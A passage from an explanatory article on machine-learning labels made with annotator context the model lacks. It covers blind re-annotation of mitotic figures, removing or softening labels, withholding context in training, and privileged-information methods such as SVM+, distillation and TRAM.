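A "cannot tell" label doesn't record how often such patches are houses, though. Suppose there are also 1,000 dull patches that look alike, of which only 20% are houses, and annotators can't tell what these are either. With the agency's earlier costs (1 unit for a missed house, 5 for a false one and 0.3 for a sharper image), it should buy images of the bright patches. For a dull patch, writing "no house" has an expected cost of 0.2, which is less than the cost of an image. A model trained on context-assisted labels would output 0.6 for bright patches and 0.2 for dull ones, so the agency could buy images of only the bright ones.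 A model that outputs "cannot tell" for both would make it buy images of the 1,000 dull patches too, which would add 100 units to its expected cost.

The option also has to go to people who don't have the context. In the mitosis study by Ganz and colleagues, pathologists who could see PHH3 had a similar option but still accepted cells that the later panel could not recognise.

### Searching with context and confirming without it

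Context is most useful for finding things that people overlook. Ganz and colleagues propose a two-stage procedure that keeps this benefit but leaves the doubtful cases to people without the context:

1. An expert searches the tissue with both stains and marks every possible mitotic figure.
2. Cells with a clear PHH3 signal and a very clear mitotic shape in H&E go straight into the dataset.
3. The organisers mix the remaining candidates with lookalikes.
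4. A panel of experts judges each cell independently, using only the H&E image and agreed criteria for its shape.
5. The dataset keeps the cells that a majority of the panel recognises.

Without lookalikes, the panel would know that every cell it received had stained brown, and this could bias its members in the same way as seeing the second stain.

Suppose a certain blurry shape is half as common among dividing cells as among lookalikes. If two-thirds of the images show dividing cells, as in the study's own panel, the odds that a cell with this shape is dividing are 2 × 0.5 = 1, a probability of 50%. If all the images show dividing cells, the probability is 100% whatever the shape, and an expert who knew this could answer "yes" every time without looking. The panel should therefore not know the proportion of lookalikes either. The lookalikes also have to be convincing, because a panel that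 can easily reject them will soon realise that everything else is a candidate.

In the procedure's second step, someone who has seen the PHH3 image decides which shapes are very clear in H&E, and hindsight bias distorts this judgement. Ganz and colleagues describe the panel's task as fairly quick, so the panel could judge every candidate instead. The search can also miss cells visible only in the H&E image, which is the model's input. An expert looking for brown nuclei may pass over cells in late telophase, whose stain has faded. A separate search of the H&E image would find them.

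Borderline cells remain a problem even with a bigger panel. If 60% of all experts would recognise a particular cell, a panel of three accepts it by majority vote about 65% of the time, and a panel of nine about 73% of the time. Recording how many experts accepted the cell preserves more information than recording only the majority decision.

Ganz and colleagues hope that their procedure will become the new gold standard for labelling mitotic figures, but they did not train a detector on labels made this way.

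### Removing labels

A developer who can't repeat the labelling can remove the labels that seem unrecoverable. The result depends on what she does with the images.

Suppose the agency's 10,000 patches are 9,000 bare fields and 1,000 bright patches, of which 600 show houses and 400 show greenhouses. A panel that sees only the coarse images recognises none of the houses. The agency could change those 600 labels to "no house". It could also delete the 600 patches but keep the 400 greenhouses, because it didn't check the "no house" labels. Either way, every bright patch left in the training set is labelled "no house", and the model learns to give bright patches a house probability of 0. If the agency edits its test set in the same way, the model scores 100% on it, but in use the model misses all 600 houses and its accuracy is 94%.

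Deleting all 1,000 bright patches avoids this false lesson, but training then doesn't determine what the model outputs for a bright patch. The agency would need another way to recognise such patches and set them aside.

In object detection, removing a mark has the same effect as changing the label to "no", because the image stays in the training set and the algorithm treats everything unmarked as background. To avoid this, the developer has to exclude that part of the image from the loss, as the visibility masks in driving data do. Rewriting X-ray reports and taking names out of captions are milder forms of removal, since they drop the unsupported claim but keep the rest of the example.

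Removal also tends to delete the hardest real cases. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 tumours, and a panel recognises 800 of them. A model finds 705 of those 800 and 20 of the other 200, which is 72.5% of all the tumours. If the developer removes the 200, the model's score rises to 88%. Patients with faint tumours will still come to the clinic, so the developer should keep those cases in the test set and report them separately. If some such cases are recoverable, removing them from training also takes away examples from which the model could have learned the faint cue.

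### Replacing hard labels with probabilities

A less drastic change is to replace each label with a probability. The agency could label every bright patch 0.6 instead of labelling houses 1 and greenhouses 0. The average loss is the same function of the model's output in both cases, so a model with plenty of data learns 0.6 either way. The change helps when a network is large enough to memorise its training labels, because it then memorises 0.6 and doesn't carry false certainty over to new patches.

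Choosing a source for the probabilities is harder. Annotators who have the context nearly always agree, so their votes give values near 0 or 1. Votes from people who see only the input reflect how people guess, so if they all guess "house", the label is 1. The work on cropped photographs used a model's predictions on held-out data, but these reflect any proxy cue the model has learned. A developer who can group items that look alike can count the context-assisted labels in each group, which is how the agency gets its 600 in 1,000. Any of these numbers will be wrong in a region where houses are rarer.

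### Giving the model the context

The mismatch disappears if the model receives whatever the annotator consulted, as the dual-stain detector in the mitosis study did. But a hospital using that detector would have to stain and scan every slide twice, which costs money, takes up storage and can damage the tissue. Ganz and colleagues therefore think double staining is unlikely to replace ordinary counting, and recommend the second stain for building datasets.

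A model that has learned to rely on context can also fail when the context is missing. *Transfer and Marginalize* (Collier, Jenatton and colleagues, 2022) tested this with information about annotators. The researchers had 16 image classifiers, plus one that answered at random, relabel the ImageNet training pictures. They then trained a new model on each picture along with which classifier had labelled it and the probability that classifier gave to its label. Neither was available in testing, so they substituted zeros or average values. Accuracy was 63.5% with zeros and 65.1% with averages, compared with 71.7% for a model that had never received the extra information.

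Collier and colleagues suspect that the filled-in values were unlike any in the training data. For example, the average of 17 identity codes is not the code of any classifier. But filling in values helped on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs that crowd workers had relabelled. Zeros gave 68.7% and averages 70.1%, compared with 67.0% without the context.

A safer approach is to withhold the context at random during training. For each bright patch, the agency tosses a coin and either supplies the sharper image or puts a "missing" marker in its place. The model learns to output nearly 1 or nearly 0 when it has the image, and 0.6 when it has the marker. One network then handles patches with and without sharper images, although it does no better on those without them than an ordinary model could.

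The coin toss is important because data missing from real records are usually missing for a reason. Suppose doctors order an MRI mainly when they suspect a stroke, and a developer trains the model with the gaps already in the hospital's records instead of removing scans at random. The model will then learn to treat the marker for a missing MRI as a sign of health. If the scanner breaks down, the model will underestimate the risk of stroke in patients who would normally have been scanned.

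When the model's output is text, the developer also has to change the label whenever she withholds the context. If a radiologist wrote "unchanged since March" and the developer hides the March scan, the example trains the model to invent a comparison. Examples that include the March scan should use the original report, and examples with a marker in its place should use a version without the comparison.

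### Training methods that use the context

Learning using privileged information, which uses the context only in training, began in 2009 with SVM+, a method by Vapnik and Vashist. A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. When the classes overlap, it lets some training examples fall inside the gap or on the wrong side, and penalizes each one for how far it does so, a distance called its slack.

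An ordinary SVM has to find a separate slack for every example. SVM+ calculates the slack ξ from the context instead:

ξ = w* · φ(z) + b*,

where φ(z) is a list of numbers that describes the context z, and training sets w* and b*. If the sharper image shows that trees cover half a roof, the formula can assign that patch a large slack, and the boundary doesn't have to bend to accommodate it. In use, the model keeps only the boundary.

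*Unifying distillation and privileged information* (Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues, 2015) explains why this might speed up learning. With n examples, the part of the error due to limited data shrinks in proportion to 1/√n when the classes overlap, but 1/n when a boundary separates them perfectly. Knowing the slacks makes the overlapping case resemble the separable one. Ignoring constants, 1,000 examples could then reduce this part of the error as much as a million would without the slacks. But *Rethinking Knowledge Transfer in Learning Using Privileged Information* (Provodin, Katsimerou and colleagues, 2024) points out that the proof applies only to a particular mathematical kind of SVM and requires the context to be highly informative about the slacks.

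Lopez-Paz and colleagues propose a method that works with any classifier, which they call generalised distillation:

1. Train a teacher model to predict the labels from the context.
2. Divide the teacher's raw scores by a number T, the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. These are the soft labels, and a higher T brings them closer together.
3. Train a student model on the ordinary input with the loss (1 − λ)ℓ(y, q) + λℓ(s, q).

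Here q is the student's output, y the original label, s the soft label and ℓ the cross-entropy. The developer chooses λ, between 0 and 1, to set how closely the student imitates the teacher. A soft label of 0.7 contains more information than the word "house", so the student may need fewer examples. Lopez-Paz and colleagues expect the largest benefit when data are scarce.

This doesn't help with the bright patches. A teacher given the sharper images might output 0.98 for each house and 0.02 for each greenhouse. The two look the same in the student's images, so the student learns the average, 0.6 × 0.98 + 0.4 × 0.02, or about 0.6. A high temperature makes this probability less accurate. With T = 4, the teacher's outputs become 0.73 and 0.27, and a student trained only on them learns 0.55.

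Collier and colleagues' method, TRAM (short for "transfer and marginalize"), uses one network with two output branches. Shared layers turn the image into a list of features. One branch predicts the label from these features and the context, and the other from the features alone. Both branches learn, but only errors from the branch with context change the shared layers. After training, the developer deploys only the shared layers and the branch without context.

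The method targets wrong labels. If one annotator answers at random, the branch that receives context can learn to disregard those answers based on the annotator's identity. The shared layers are then less likely to memorise them and can learn features from the good labels. The branch without context still learns an average over contexts, P(Y|X), which Collier and colleagues prove is the best approximation to P(Y|X,Z) for a model without access to the context Z.

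### When these methods help

TRAM raised accuracy from 67.0% to 70.1% on CIFAR-10H and from 71.7% to 72.5% on the relabelled ImageNet. Ordinary distillation, in which neither teacher nor student receives context, did about as well, at 70.1% and 72.6%. Combining TRAM with distillation gave the best results, 71.8% and 73.8%.

*When does Privileged Information Explain Away Label Noise?* (Ortiz-Jimenez, Collier and colleagues, 2023) investigates what kind of context works by training models on datasets with many wrong labels and testing them on correct ones. The table gives accuracy in percent without context and for TRAM with three kinds of context. "Ideal context" is an artificial signal that contains the annotator's label if it is wrong and zeros if it is right.

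| Dataset | No context | Recorded annotator details | The training label itself | Ideal context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 55.0 | 64.9 | 38.3 | 67.8 |
| CIFAR-10N | 80.6 | 80.5 | 48.9 | 89.3 |
| CIFAR-100N | 60.4 | 59.7 | 34.9 | 67.4 |
| ImageNet-PI | 47.7 | 53.3 | 41.0 | 56.5 |

Recorded annotation details helped when they described each label individually. They made almost no difference in CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, where they were averages over batches of pictures. When the detail provided was the label itself, accuracy collapsed. The branch that received the label could copy it without using the picture, so the shared layers learned little about pictures.

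Hidden context, such as a second stain or a cut avocado, may therefore harm TRAM, because it almost gives the label away. That is also why it is useful to annotators. It is not equivalent to the label, though, because a network must still learn to read a second stain but can copy a label immediately. The goal is also different, because labels in these datasets are often wrong even though the picture shows the right answer, whereas labels made with hidden context can be right even though the picture lacks the evidence.

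Provodin and colleagues doubt that the context causes even the reported gains. They repeated an experiment by Lopez-Paz and colleagues that resembles the agency's problem, in which a teacher reads handwritten digits at 28 by 28 pixels and a student reads them at 7 by 7. The student did better than an ordinary model after 50 passes through the data, but this advantage soon disappeared with further training. In an artificial task with 50 input features, distillation raised accuracy from 87% to 95% with 200 examples but made no difference with 2,000.

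TRAM was also tested on a curve, sin(2πx), with 30% of the labels replaced by random numbers that average zero. It did equally well with zeros in place of the context, which suggests that its advantage early in training came from the network's design. After enough training, TRAM and an ordinary model both approached the average label at each x, 0.7 sin(2πx), instead of the true curve.

On four real datasets, neither TRAM nor distillation improved on ordinary training. One task was to predict whether an online shopper would buy a product, and the context was whether the shopper later clicked on it or put it in their basket. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 100, a model that could use this context when making predictions scored 73.2. Without it, the ordinary model scored 63.1, and models trained with either method scored 62.9. The datasets were tables and the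 networks had only two layers, so image models might behave differently.

*Quantifying the Value of Privileged Information Using a PAC-Bayesian Approach* (Bokov, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) separates these two questions by distinguishing the potential of the context from the part that remains when the context is gone. It measures potential by comparing how well candidate models fit the training data with and without the context, averaged over all the candidates. A rule then turns a model with context into one without it, for example by averaging its outputs over the likely contexts. If this rule raises the training error too much, the potential is lost. The bright patches are an extreme case, because a model with the sharper images makes almost no errors, and averaging its outputs brings it back to 0.6.

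In two small artificial tasks, with 8 and 50 training examples, the measure of potential rose and fell with the actual benefit. Bokov and colleagues chose tasks in which removing the context was simple, so these results don't show that the measure would work for an image model that depends heavily on its context.

*Toward Privileged Foundation Models* (2026) argues that extra training information can help even if it is already implicit in the data. It shows in theory that summary statistics of the data can reduce the lowest error that a model of fixed design can reach. A limited model may fail to work out these statistics from the data alone.

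None of these training methods can restore information missing from X. The lowest possible loss on the bright patches is still 0.673 nats, and using context during training can at most help a model get closer to it.

### Choosing a remedy

The table matches the remedies to what a developer is likely to find. More than one row can apply to the same dataset.

| Situation | Remedy | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
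| People can't see the evidence, but a model predicts the label well on new data | keep the context-assisted labels and collect more examples | the model may be using a proxy cue |
| The label is unrecoverable, and users can act on probabilities | keep the labels, or replace them with probabilities, and show users the probabilities | the mix of cases may change |
| The label is unrecoverable, and the output must be a definite statement | use input-only labels with a "cannot tell" option | the model won't learn cues that people miss |
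| Annotators overlook many visible objects | search with context and confirm without it | experts may disagree about borderline cases |
| A few labels are unrecoverable, and nobody can relabel them | exclude them from the training loss but keep them in the test set | the model's output for such cases is unpredictable |
| The context will usually be available in use | add it to the input and withhold it at random in training | real gaps may not be random |
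| Many labels are wrong, and details about the annotators help to explain which | try TRAM or distillation, and compare with ordinary training for just as long | the context may give the label away |
| The decision depends on a fact that the input lacks | buy a better sensor or refer the case to a person | cost and delay |

### What to record about annotator context

People who publish a dataset can't say in advance which labels will be unrecoverable, because this depends on what each developer gives the model, as with the land-cover labels based on 24 satellite images. But publishers can record the annotator context, and each developer can then compare it with her own model's input. A useful record would contain:

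- every source the annotators could open, with its resolution and how long before or after the main image someone captured it
- the instructions for using each source, including what to do when it was missing
- which sources existed for each item, and which ones the annotator opened
- individual votes and "cannot tell" answers, as well as the final label
- where the publishers have stored the context, or why they could not keep it
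- the results of any blind re-annotation, with the number of lookalikes
- all later removals and edits, with the original labels preserved.

The entry for one of the agency's patches might read: "Annotator opened a sharper image taken 12 days earlier. Label: house. Blind check: one 'house', two 'cannot tell'."

Annotation software can collect much of this information automatically. Han and colleagues' software saved mouse movements, clicks and times while people selected pictures for ImageNet classes. The original ImageNet project had kept only the selections, so the team had to repeat the work to get these logs. This cost $24,000 with one worker per picture, and would have cost about $240,000 with ten, as in the original project.
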